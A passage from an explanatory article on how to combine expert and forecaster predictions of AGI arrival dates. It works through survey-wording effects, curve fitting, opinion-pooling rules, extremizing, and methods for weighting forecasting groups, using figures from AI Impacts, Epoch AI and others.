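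The stages can be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but user numbers don't measure how far an economy has reorganised around a technology. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

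The AI Impacts, Metaculus and XPT questions are worded in terms of capability. The AI Futures Project's calculation of when AI revenue will reach $100 trillion concerns deployment and social effect, because revenue arrives only after customers put the systems to work. Converting one kind of forecast into another requires an estimate of the delay between the stages. A known delay of five years would simply move the whole curve five years later, but nobody has measured the delay for AGI, and an uncertain delay would also widen the curve. It is safer to choose the stage that matters for the decision, which is capability for rules about dangerous systems and economic effects for retraining programmes.

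Some people who disagree about AI's economic effects may disagree mainly about its capabilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. That suggests the two groups differ more about what AI will be able to do than about how it would affect jobs. But Anthropic was surveying its own employees, and unemployment is only one economic effect.

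### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of the question also affects the forecasts. A random half of AI Impacts' respondents gave years for set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for set periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI). In 2023, forecasts from the people who gave years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years earlier than forecasts from those who gave probabilities, which reached it in 2057.

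The raw answers that Adamczewski reports show the effect. The median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years among people who gave years, but the median chance within 20 years was 30% among people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally, and the published forecast of 2047 combines the two.

AI Impacts asked about both HLMI and full automation in both question formats, so format can't explain the gap between those two forecasts. Format does affect comparisons between surveys. XPT participants gave years for set probabilities, so the researchers' closest comparable date is 2040. Using that date makes the gap between researchers and XPT superforecasters 20 years instead of 13.

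Wording can have much larger effects on estimates of unlikely events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of rare events.

The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported the results of LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and the question's design also drew criticism. A commenter on the panel's announcement objected that the scenario closest to reality could still be a poor match, and that predicting colleagues' choices was confusing. The commenter also quoted forecasters' written reasons to argue that they had read the scenarios very differently. One forecaster thought the moderate scenario was achievable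 with existing technology, except perhaps for the robotics, while another associated it with AI doing software tasks that take people weeks or months.

The institute corrected only how it reported the results. One of the forecasters, who had also misdescribed the question, thought the mistake was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Defenders of the survey said that the misstatement was slight and that they knew of no better way to find out what experts think. The scenario answers should stay out of the average because no formula turns them into a probability of AGI, though the defenders may be right about surveys in general. The panel also gave probabilities in response to a separate question about AGI, and those can be included after one conversion.

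### Conditional answers

The LEAP experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Multiplying these gives an overall 40% chance by 2050. Their unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and must be 100% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2062, and a curve that rises faster at first would reach it sooner.

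This calculation treats the two medians as one person's answers, but they may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians gives the correct median if the experts rank in the same order on both questions. That may be roughly true, since people who are surer that AGI will come probably expect it sooner, but checking requires the individual answers.

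The HLMI forecasts are also conditional on science continuing without major disruption. HLMI could still arrive after a disruption, so the calculation needs a second term for that case. If there is a 10% chance of disruption, and a 20% chance of HLMI by 2047 given disruption, the survey's 50% becomes 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 47%.

### Old answers

A forecast made years ago includes some probability for dates that have since passed. Suppose someone gave HLMI a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2047, which is close to the combined forecast in the 2023 survey. If 2026 ends without HLMI, she has to drop the first 10% and rescale the remaining 90% so that it adds up to 100%. If nothing else has changed, her chance by 2047 is now

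(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44

Her median therefore moves past 2047 because time has gone by. The correction is small for long timelines, since the XPT superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of AGI before 2035. It is much larger for someone who gave a 25% chance by 2026, which is how 80,000 Hours interprets the company leaders' views. If that person also gave 60% by 2030, the 60% falls to 47% when AGI hasn't arrived by 2026.

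For a group, it is best to update each member's forecast before averaging. If one of two forecasters gave 20% by 2026 and 100% by 2047, and the other gave zero for both, their averages would be 10% and 50%, which the formula would turn into 44%. Updating each forecast first would give 100% and zero, which average to 50%.

Adjusting a survey forecast for new evidence is harder. To update on a new AI system, an analyst would need to know how likely the forecaster thought such a system was if AGI were ten years away, and how likely if it were fifty. Surveys don't collect those judgements. An analyst also can't apply a standard correction based on past revisions, because forecasts of different things have moved by very different amounts over the same period. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecasts moved earlier by an average of one year for 32 narrower tasks,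 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for full automation.

An analyst can still guess what an earlier group would think today. But if she bases the guess on recent capability trends, the average will include part of a bottom-up forecast, and later agreement between the two methods won't be independent confirmation.

### Filling in missing points

Groups often publish only two or three points on their timeline, so an analyst who needs estimates for other years has to fit a curve to them. A common choice is the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves defined by two numbers, shape and scale, so two points are enough to determine the curve.

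The 2023 survey's forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, about 4 and 24 years after the survey. A gamma curve with a shape of about 1.07 and a scale of about 31.6 years passes through both points, as does a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Comparing the two with the survey's own combined curve, with further points from Adamczewski, shows how well each fits.

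| Chance of HLMI | Gamma | Lognormal | Survey's combined curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2047 | 2047 |
| 80% | 2077 | 2101 | 2110 |

The curves barely differ between the two fitted points but separate quickly beyond them. The gamma curve reaches 90% in 2099, and the lognormal curve in 2167. The gamma curve's 80% year is 33 years too early. AI Impacts used gamma curves for its individual respondents, but an average of forecasts from many people who disagree strongly has a longer tail than a typical individual forecast.

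Gamma curves can also misrepresent individuals, because they generally can't match three answers exactly. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve changed to 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that passed through all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed. The choice of curve matters much more when there are only two points for a whole group.

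Gamma and lognormal curves also rise towards 100%, so they assume that AGI eventually arrives. For a group like the LEAP experts, an analyst should fit the curve to the forecast conditional on AGI arriving, then multiply by the chance that it arrives at all. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, which is harmless when averaging probabilities but badly distorts an average of years. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000.

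## Combining the groups into one probability

Suppose an analyst has converted four groups' forecasts to one definition of AGI, and the forecasts for AGI by 2035 are 60%, 40%, 20% and 5%. She still has to choose a rule for combining them, which statisticians call an opinion pool. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed an already large literature on these rules. If each group gets a quarter of the weight, the three most common rules give these answers.

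| Rule | What it does | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Averages the probabilities | 31% |
| Median | Takes the midpoint of the two middle groups | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Averages the logarithms of the odds | 25% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by six percentage points, while the groups differ by 55. The rules' answers can differ much more when one group is very confident.

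### The linear pool

Written as a formula, the linear pool is:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In the example, this is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.3125.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each of several rules produces the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each is weighted by its chance of applying. This is the case for an analyst who thinks that one group has the right picture of AI progress but can't tell which. She gives the first group a 25% chance of being right and AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if it is, then does the same for the other groups.

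The effect of a group's revision on the linear pool depends only on how many percentage points its forecast moves. If the most sceptical group cuts its probability of AGI by 2035 from 5% to 1%, a fivefold reduction, the pool drops by one point. Even if that group forecast zero, the pool would still be 30%, because the other three forecasts would be unchanged.

### The geometric mean of odds

This rule works on odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and raises each group's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying:

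pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

The four groups' odds are 1.5, 0.667, 0.25 and 0.0526. Their product is 0.0132, and its fourth root is 0.339. Dividing 0.339 by 1.339 converts these odds to a probability of 25%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result to a probability gives the same answer.

The result is lower than the linear pool because 5% is a much stronger opinion than 60%. A 60% forecast means odds of only 1.5 to 1 in favour, which the 40% forecast cancels exactly, while a 5% forecast means odds of 19 to 1 against. A strong opinion in favour would raise the result in the same way. If the most optimistic group said 99% instead of 60%, the geometric mean would rise to 49%, but the linear pool would reach only 41%.

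*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as a strength, since experts who give very low probabilities may know something others don't. It also cites evidence that the rule usually beats the linear pool on real data. The rule suits groups that have each weighed all the evidence they know of, much of it shared. According to Tammet and colleagues, it is exact when the forecasts repeat the same evidence, because averaging the log odds avoids counting that evidence twice.

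The choice also depends on how one wants to score forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches the linear pool to the squared-error score and the geometric mean of odds to the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Each pool guarantees the largest improvement over picking a group at random, as measured by its matching score. In the example, a forecast of 25% beats the groups' average logarithmic score by 0.13 whether or not AGI arrives by 2035. A forecast of 31% beats it by 0.34 if AGI arrives but by only 0.05 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it suits someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

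Each rule is also inconsistent in a way the other isn't. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't, so everyone's odds double. The linear pool gives 44% if the four groups update before their forecasts are averaged, but 48% if the forecasts are averaged before the update. The geometric mean of odds gives 40% in either order.

Pooling with the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example that also applies to timelines. Three experts divide the future into three periods, the last of which includes "never". Each expert gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the linear pool gives each period a third. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*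 (2022) cites a proof that no formula can avoid both problems. An analyst who pools odds should therefore pool the cumulative probability for each year and subtract to get the probability of any period, which at least makes the periods sum to 100%.

### When one group is nearly certain

The next table keeps the other three groups at 60%, 40% and 20% and lowers only the most sceptical forecast.

| Lowest forecast | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
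|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 30% | 7% |
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Each tenfold cut in one group's odds divides the pooled odds by about 1.8, so one group can pull the pooled odds arbitrarily close to zero. The effect is stronger with only two groups. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) points out that pooling 0.1% with 50% gives about 3%. If one group forecasts exactly 0%, the pooled forecast is also 0%, unless another group forecasts 100%, in which case the formula gives no answer.

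Surveys can easily produce exact zeros. If most members of a group answer "0%" for a near date, perhaps because they round, the group's median is zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which compares ways of combining AI models' forecasts, follows a convention that returns 0% whenever one forecast is 0% and none is 100%. That makes little sense for AGI, because few people who answer "0%" are certain that it won't arrive by that date. Replacing the zero with a small number is more reasonable, but the result then depends heavily on which number the analyst chooses. Using 1% gives a pooled forecast of 18%, while 0.1% gives 11%.

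How much influence a near-zero forecast should have depends on the group's reasons for it. The forecast should pull the average down sharply if the group has found a physical obstacle to AGI before 2035, but not if the group simply thinks AGI sounds like science fiction. The linear pool is the safer choice when the reasons are unknown.

### The median

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of them. Here it is 30%, halfway between 20% and 40%. The median would stay the same even if the top forecast rose from 60% to 95% and the bottom one fell to zero.

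This makes the median a good defence against careless or strategic answers, particularly in a large survey. It is less useful for a handful of groups, because it then depends heavily on which ones the analyst includes and on the exact answers of one or two of them. If a fifth group joins and also says 5%, the median drops from 30% to 20%, and if it says 60%, the median rises to 40%. The linear pool would move only to 26% or 37%.

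An analyst can also build a whole timeline by taking the experts' median cumulative probability for each year. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that this curve is better calibrated than a linear pool when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. AGI forecasters aren't independent, and nobody knows whether they are well calibrated.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a pooled probability away from the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula:

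new probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Extremizing multiplies the log odds by *a*, so a value of 1 changes nothing and larger values move the probability further from 50%. An illustrative value of *a* = 2.5 changes the example's linear pool from 31% to 12% and its geometric mean from 25% to 6%.

One of their two reasons for doing this is that random error is lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the best available forecast is 99%, a person can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, so the mean of several people's answers ends up too low. This doesn't affect the median. The other reason applies to every method of pooling. A sensible forecaster gives a less extreme probability because she knows others have information she lacks. If two people start from even odds and each reach 60% using separate evidence, someone with all their evidence would multiply their odds and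 say 69%.

Extremizing has worked well on questions about world events. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula based on log odds, with one adjustable parameter, on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The formula outperformed several widely used alternatives.

For AGI, though, it isn't clear whether extremizing should raise or lower the average. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that the starting point should be the probability everyone would have given before seeing any particular evidence, not 50%. In a city where it rains on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one because it is further from 10%. Laplace's rule gives AGI about a 12% chance over the ten years to 2035. If that is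 the starting point, extremizing should raise the groups' average of 31%. Multiplying the average's distance from 12% by 1.5 gives 41%, whereas multiplying its distance from 50% by 1.5 gives 22%.

The gap becomes absurdly large if the analyst assumes that the four groups have entirely separate evidence. The correct method is then to multiply the groups' odds and divide out the extra copies of the starting odds. Extending Tammet and colleagues' two-source formula to four groups gives 84% with a starting probability of 12% and about 1% with a starting probability of 50%.

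Neither number is credible, because the groups read the same benchmark results and often the same forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can even reverse it. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) found that extremizing gives a much better guarantee than averaging if the starting probability is known and each extra expert adds less than the one before. When only the forecasts are known, no method substantially improves on the plain average. Baron and colleagues also found data in which the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were far too confident.

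Researchers usually choose *a* by checking which values would have worked on past questions. No AGI forecasts have resolved yet, and a value taken from geopolitical forecasting would carry over assumptions about how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so for AGI it is better to leave the pooled probability unadjusted.

### Averaging years

The rules so far fix a year and combine the probabilities. An analyst can instead fix a probability, such as 50%, and average the years in which the groups reach it:

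Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

Here Q₁(p) is the year by which the first group gives AGI a chance of *p*. This method is called quantile averaging. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls it horizontal and the linear pool vertical, which are the directions in which they average on a graph with years along the bottom. The four-group example can't show the difference because it has only one point from each group.

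Two groups with complete timelines can be combined with a linear pool or a quantile average. Suppose both timelines are bell curves with a standard deviation of four years, one centred on the start of 2032 and the other on the start of 2060. The linear pool has a peak at each of those dates and a deep trough between them, while the quantile average has a single peak at the start of 2046. Both have a median at the start of 2046, but the chance of AGI between the start of 2041 and the start of 2051 is only about 1% under the linear pool and 79% under the quantile average.

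Both groups think AGI is very unlikely in that decade, so the quantile average has turned a sharp disagreement into a confident forecast that both groups reject. Pooling the odds for each date concentrates the forecast even more, putting about 98% of the probability in that decade, although the thin tails of bell curves exaggerate this. Only the linear pool preserves the disagreement. Its standard deviation is almost 15 years, compared with four for the quantile average.

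The difference in width holds generally. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always have the same mean and that quantile averaging has the lower variance. Quantile averaging also did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, explain why averaging probabilities, also called the linear pool, can do worse. Pooling tends to widen the forecast, which helps if the individual forecasts are overconfident but makes the pool too wide if they are already about as wide as they should be.

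Averaging quantiles does seem to produce overconfident forecasts in other fields. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies that collected expert judgements, and rejected the statistical accuracy of the quantile average at the 5% level in 28 of them. Economists forecasting inflation mostly disagree about amounts, whereas AGI forecasters disagree about whether current methods will work at all. That is closer to the case of the two bell curves, so the linear pool seems the better default for timelines.

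Averaging years can also fail when a group thinks AGI may never come. For example, a group that gives AGI a 45% chance of ever arriving has no median year to put into the formula. The linear pool can use that group's forecast without adjustment.

### Todd's five dates

People often average years anyway, because summary tables list years. The 80,000 Hours table gives the following dates for a 25% chance of AGI.

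| Group | 25% year |
|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 |
| Metaculus users | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2032 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 |

The mean of the groups' dates is 2032 and the median is 2029. Without the 2022 superforecasters, the mean is 2028.5. With the newer Metaculus date of 2029 and the superforecasters' date of 2048 from the article's text, the mean is about 2033, the median is about 2029, and the mean without the superforecasters is about 2029.

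It would be wrong to report any of these years as the expert consensus, partly because each is the year by which AGI is given a 25% chance of arriving. Someone who accepted 2032 would still think AGI three times as likely to arrive later, or never, as to arrive by then. A headline reading "experts expect AGI in 2032" would misstate even the average.

The mean also depends on which groups are included. Dropping the superforecasters moves it almost four years earlier, and there is a good case for doing so because they answered before ChatGPT. But an analyst could also drop the company leaders, arguing that their 2026 date is an interpretation of loose remarks by people with money at stake, and the mean would become 2034.

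The median hardly changes, but it is Samotsvety's date, 2029, which rests on the forecasts of eight people in January 2023. It is at most a consensus among those eight. The five groups also forecast different events, so the median isn't the middle opinion about any single event.

A linear pool of the groups would not reach 25% in 2032 either. One date per group isn't enough to find the year when it would, because that depends on how far above 25% the company leaders and Metaculus users would be by, say, 2030, and how far below it the superforecasters would be.

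### How Epoch AI pooled its forecasts

Epoch AI's 2023 review is the fullest published attempt at this kind of pooling, though it is now out of date. Epoch collected five models of when transformative AI or AGI would arrive and five forecasts based on people's overall judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch then averaged their weights. Among the models, Cotra's biological anchors got half the weight and Davidson's semi-informative priors got 28%. Among the judgement-based forecasts, Samotsvety got 40% and the AI Impacts survey got 8%.

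Epoch then fitted a gamma curve to each forecast and pooled the curves. It used the linear pool for the models because they start from rival assumptions. This method multiplies the chance that each model's assumptions hold by the chance of AGI if they do, then adds the results. Epoch used the geometric mean of odds for the judgements because each judgement already reflected many considerations.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | Median | 90% year |
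|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Five judgements, geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The two medians are 44 years apart, mostly because the people expected AGI much sooner than the models predicted. The two rows also use different pooling rules, but these explain little of the gap. For the published 2050 judgements, the linear pool gives 57%, the same as the geometric mean. For the published 2050 model figures, the linear pool gives 29% and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. (Epoch's own figure is 27%, probably because it pooled the fitted curves.)

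Epoch AI warned that the pooling method mattered even more than the weights, especially for the models, but its published figures for 2050 don't show this. With the linear pool, the probability by 2050 is 16% using one staff member's weights and 41% using another's, while the two pooling rules differ by only five points. The warning is more accurate for averages of years. One model, with just 3% of the weight, had a median later than the year 3000. Compared with a median of 2052, that would add at least 28 years to the weighted average of the medians.

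The models' pooled median of 2089 is also a poor guide to what any of them implied. Biological anchors and a model of brain emulation had medians of 2052 and 2064, and the other three models had medians after 2100. The pooled median doesn't show the width of the pooled curve, which has 990 years between its 10% and 90% points.

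## Deciding how much weight each group deserves

The case for giving equal weight to eight Samotsvety members, a survey of AI researchers and the heads of AI companies is that an analyst needs data to find better weights, and there is almost none for AGI. Nobody has to think the groups are exactly equally reliable to accept this argument, and nobody does think so.

Statisticians have long tried to improve on equal weights. A method from 1969 finds the weights that minimize expected squared error, provided the analyst knows how large each forecaster's errors tend to be and how those errors are correlated. In practice, those weights often do worse than a plain average, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In their review *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report, for example, that the plain average beat the individual methods in an early competition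 covering 1,001 data series, and that few weighting schemes have beaten it at forecasting economic growth and unemployment.

The usual explanation for why equal weights often outperform calculated ones is that the calculation relies on inaccurate estimates. Weighting five groups requires 15 estimates, five for the size of each group's errors and ten for how each pair's errors move together. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that weights estimated this way can be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

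Suppose two groups are equally accurate, and an analyst weights them in inverse proportion to their mean squared errors on five resolved questions each. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, luck alone has about a one in five chance of making one group look at least 3.4 times as accurate as the other. The lucky group then gets at least 77% of the weight, and the combined forecast's expected squared error is at least 30% higher than with equal weights. By comparison, if one group's expected squared error really is twice the other's, equal weights make the combined forecast's expected squared error only 12.5% higher than the best weights would.

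*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a different explanation, that uncertainty in the underlying forecasts can easily outweigh any difference the weights make. Under either explanation, fitting weights to a short record wastes effort. Fitted weights can beat equal weights when there is enough data. In a later competition with 100,000 data series, a method that learned its weights from the whole collection came second. For AGI, there are no resolved forecasts to learn weights from.

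According to Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, equal weights are the best fixed weights when all the forecasters have the same expected accuracy and every pair is expected to disagree by the same amount. He considers equal accuracy a plausible default when track records are short, as they are for AGI. Equal disagreement is harder to believe of Todd's five groups, because the years by which Metaculus users and Samotsvety gave AGI a 25% chance were only two years apart, while the 2022 superforecasters' year was about two decades later than either.

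### What disagreement does for an average

An average of forecasts has a smaller squared error than its members typically do, as the earlier example of 20% and 80% showed. The difference is exactly the spread of the forecasts:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the groups − spread

The spread is the mean squared difference between the groups' forecasts and their average. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a one-step proof. Each group's error is the average's error plus the group's difference from the average. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which disappears when added up over the groups because their differences from the average cancel.

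Applied to the four groups that gave AGI by 2035 a 60%, 40%, 20% and 5% chance, the equation works out as follows.

| | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the groups | 0.516 | 0.141 |
| Spread | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.473 | 0.098 |

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, illustrates the equation with a 1906 contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The mean squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their spread was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the average was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the average was off by less than a pound.

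Averaging can't improve the AGI forecasts nearly as much as it improved the guesses of the ox's weight. Some people there guessed too high and others too low, so their errors cancelled. But AGI either arrives or it doesn't, so the four groups' forecasts, which all fall between 0% and 100%, will be either all too low or all too high. Averaging them removes 8% of the mean squared error if AGI arrives and 31% if it doesn't.

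The equation compares the average only with a typical group, so the better groups can still be more accurate than the average. It also holds for any set of weights, as long as the same weights are used throughout, so it gives no reason to prefer equal weights.

More disagreement also doesn't necessarily make an average more accurate. If the most optimistic group raised its forecast from 60% to 95%, the spread would almost triple, to 0.116. But if AGI then didn't arrive, the squared error of the average would be 0.160 instead of 0.098, because the group's own error would grow by more than the spread. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for overlooking this, and gives an example in which the spread more than triples while the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

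Some people also use the equation to argue for modesty, meaning that a person who disagrees with others should move to the average. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to that use. The average is better than a random pick, but a forecaster with good reason to think her analysis is better than most isn't picking at random.

### How many independent opinions there are

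Five groups that make the same mistakes are worth little more than one. To see how much more, let each group's error be the number of years between its median and the year AGI arrives. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help* (2026) gives the expected squared error of a weighted average in terms of each forecaster's own squared error and the error that each pair shares. If *n* groups are equally accurate, with an expected squared error of σ², and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula for equal weights reduces to

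σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. With unrelated errors the result would be σ²/*n*, so the effective number of independent groups is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five groups whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent groups (5/(1 + 4 × 0.6)). If each group's forecast is typically off by ten years, the average of five independent forecasts would typically be off by about 4.5 years, but the average of these five would be off by more than eight.

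| Correlation between errors | Effective number for five groups | Limit with any number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column shows that finding more groups doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred groups would still give less information than two independent ones.

Nobody can measure the correlation between the groups' errors on AGI, because the arrival date is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. All the groups see the same benchmark results, so if those results overstate how useful AI systems are, all the groups will be too optimistic. They also read the same reports and one another's forecasts. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. A war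 over Taiwan that stopped the supply of chips would throw off the forecasts of every group that hadn't allowed for it.

The groups also share members and selection methods. For example, adding the AI Futures Project as a sixth group would count Eli Lifland twice, because he also belongs to Samotsvety. And 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus users, the superforecasters and Samotsvety all earned their reputations by forecasting near-term current events. That skill may not carry over to a new technology decades away. If it doesn't, three of the five groups lose their main qualification, and those three make up 60% of an equally weighted average.

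Including a weak group is also riskier when the groups' errors are correlated. If two groups' errors are independent, their equal-weighted average is more accurate than the better group alone unless the other group's squared error is more than three times as large. At a correlation of 0.6, that threshold falls to about 1.5 times.

If all groups are equally accurate and every pair of groups has equally correlated errors, equal weights are still best, although averaging reduces error less than it would if the groups' errors were independent. Unequal correlations change the best weights. Suppose three groups are equally accurate, the first two have errors correlated at 0.9, and the third's errors are independent of both. The best weights are then about 26%, 26% and 49%, so the first two count almost as a single group.

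### Where one group ends and another begins

Equal weighting is less neutral than it seems, because someone has to decide what counts as a group, and that decision can change the pooled forecast even if nobody changes their mind. In the four-group example, the linear pool is 31%. Splitting the most optimistic group into two groups that both forecast 60% raises it to 37%. Splitting the most sceptical group instead lowers it to 26%.

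Merging groups has similar effects. If the analyst merges the groups at 60% and 40% into one group at 50%, the pooled forecast falls to 25%. If she instead merges the other two into one group at 12.5%, it rises to 37.5%. She could get a result as low as 25% or as high as 37.5% and still truthfully say that she gave every group the same weight.

Real groups can also be weighted equally in more than one way. 80,000 Hours puts its five groups under two headings, with company leaders and published researchers as AI experts and the other three as expert forecasters. The AI experts get 40% of the total weight if the five groups count equally, but 50% if the two headings do.

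A sensible rule is to give a group its own weight if its members have evidence or methods that the other groups lack, and to have groups that would make nearly the same mistakes share one weight. By that standard, company leaders and academic researchers are separate groups because the leaders see unreleased systems. Two panels of superforecasters recruited in the same way and questioned in the same month would count as one group.

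### Weighting by record

The best-developed alternative to equal weights is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model. The analyst asks experts to estimate the quantity of interest and to answer calibration questions whose answers she knows or will soon learn. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, say there are usually about ten of these questions, all from the experts' own field. For each question, experts give quantiles, such as the values they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

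The analyst then gives each expert two scores, which Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match the results. An expert's ranges from 5% to 95% should contain the true answer about nine times in ten. If they contain it only four times in ten questions, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well just by making every range very wide. The analyst bases each expert's weight on the product of the two scores.

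*Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. That comparison favors the method because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. Researchers rarely learn the true values of the quantities of interest later, so they usually have to set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

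Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also found that the median of a performance-weighted combination of distributions improved on their baseline's prediction error by 58%, compared with 29% for an equally weighted combination. These results conflict less with the forecast combination puzzle than they seem to. Cooke's method can give badly calibrated experts almost no weight, which helps when most experts are badly calibrated. In many economic comparisons the forecasters are closer in quality, so unequal weights help less.

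An analyst could test the groups with calibration questions about AI, such as the amount of compute in next year's largest training run, a benchmark score or a company's revenue. But all the groups would have to answer the same questions, and company leaders have shown no sign of agreeing to that. The outcomes also tend to be correlated. In a year of fast progress, forecasters who always expect it will look well calibrated on every question. If the surprises on ten questions have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the questions are worth only about 1.6 independent tests. Success at predicting next year's benchmarks may also reveal little about skill at predicting AGI.

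Existing records at least allow a weaker form of the method, which counts a clearly failed forecast against the group that made it. 80,000 Hours does this informally for the researchers and the 2022 superforecasters.

### Weighting by knowledge, date or head count

Weighting groups by domain knowledge requires a measure of what each group knows and evidence that knowing more leads to better forecasts. Publications and access to unreleased models could serve as measures, but the evidence is harder to find. In the XPT, the nine AI specialists had the same median year as the experts as a whole, though nine people are too few to settle the question. Weighting by knowledge would also give more weight to company leaders, who have a financial interest in short timelines.

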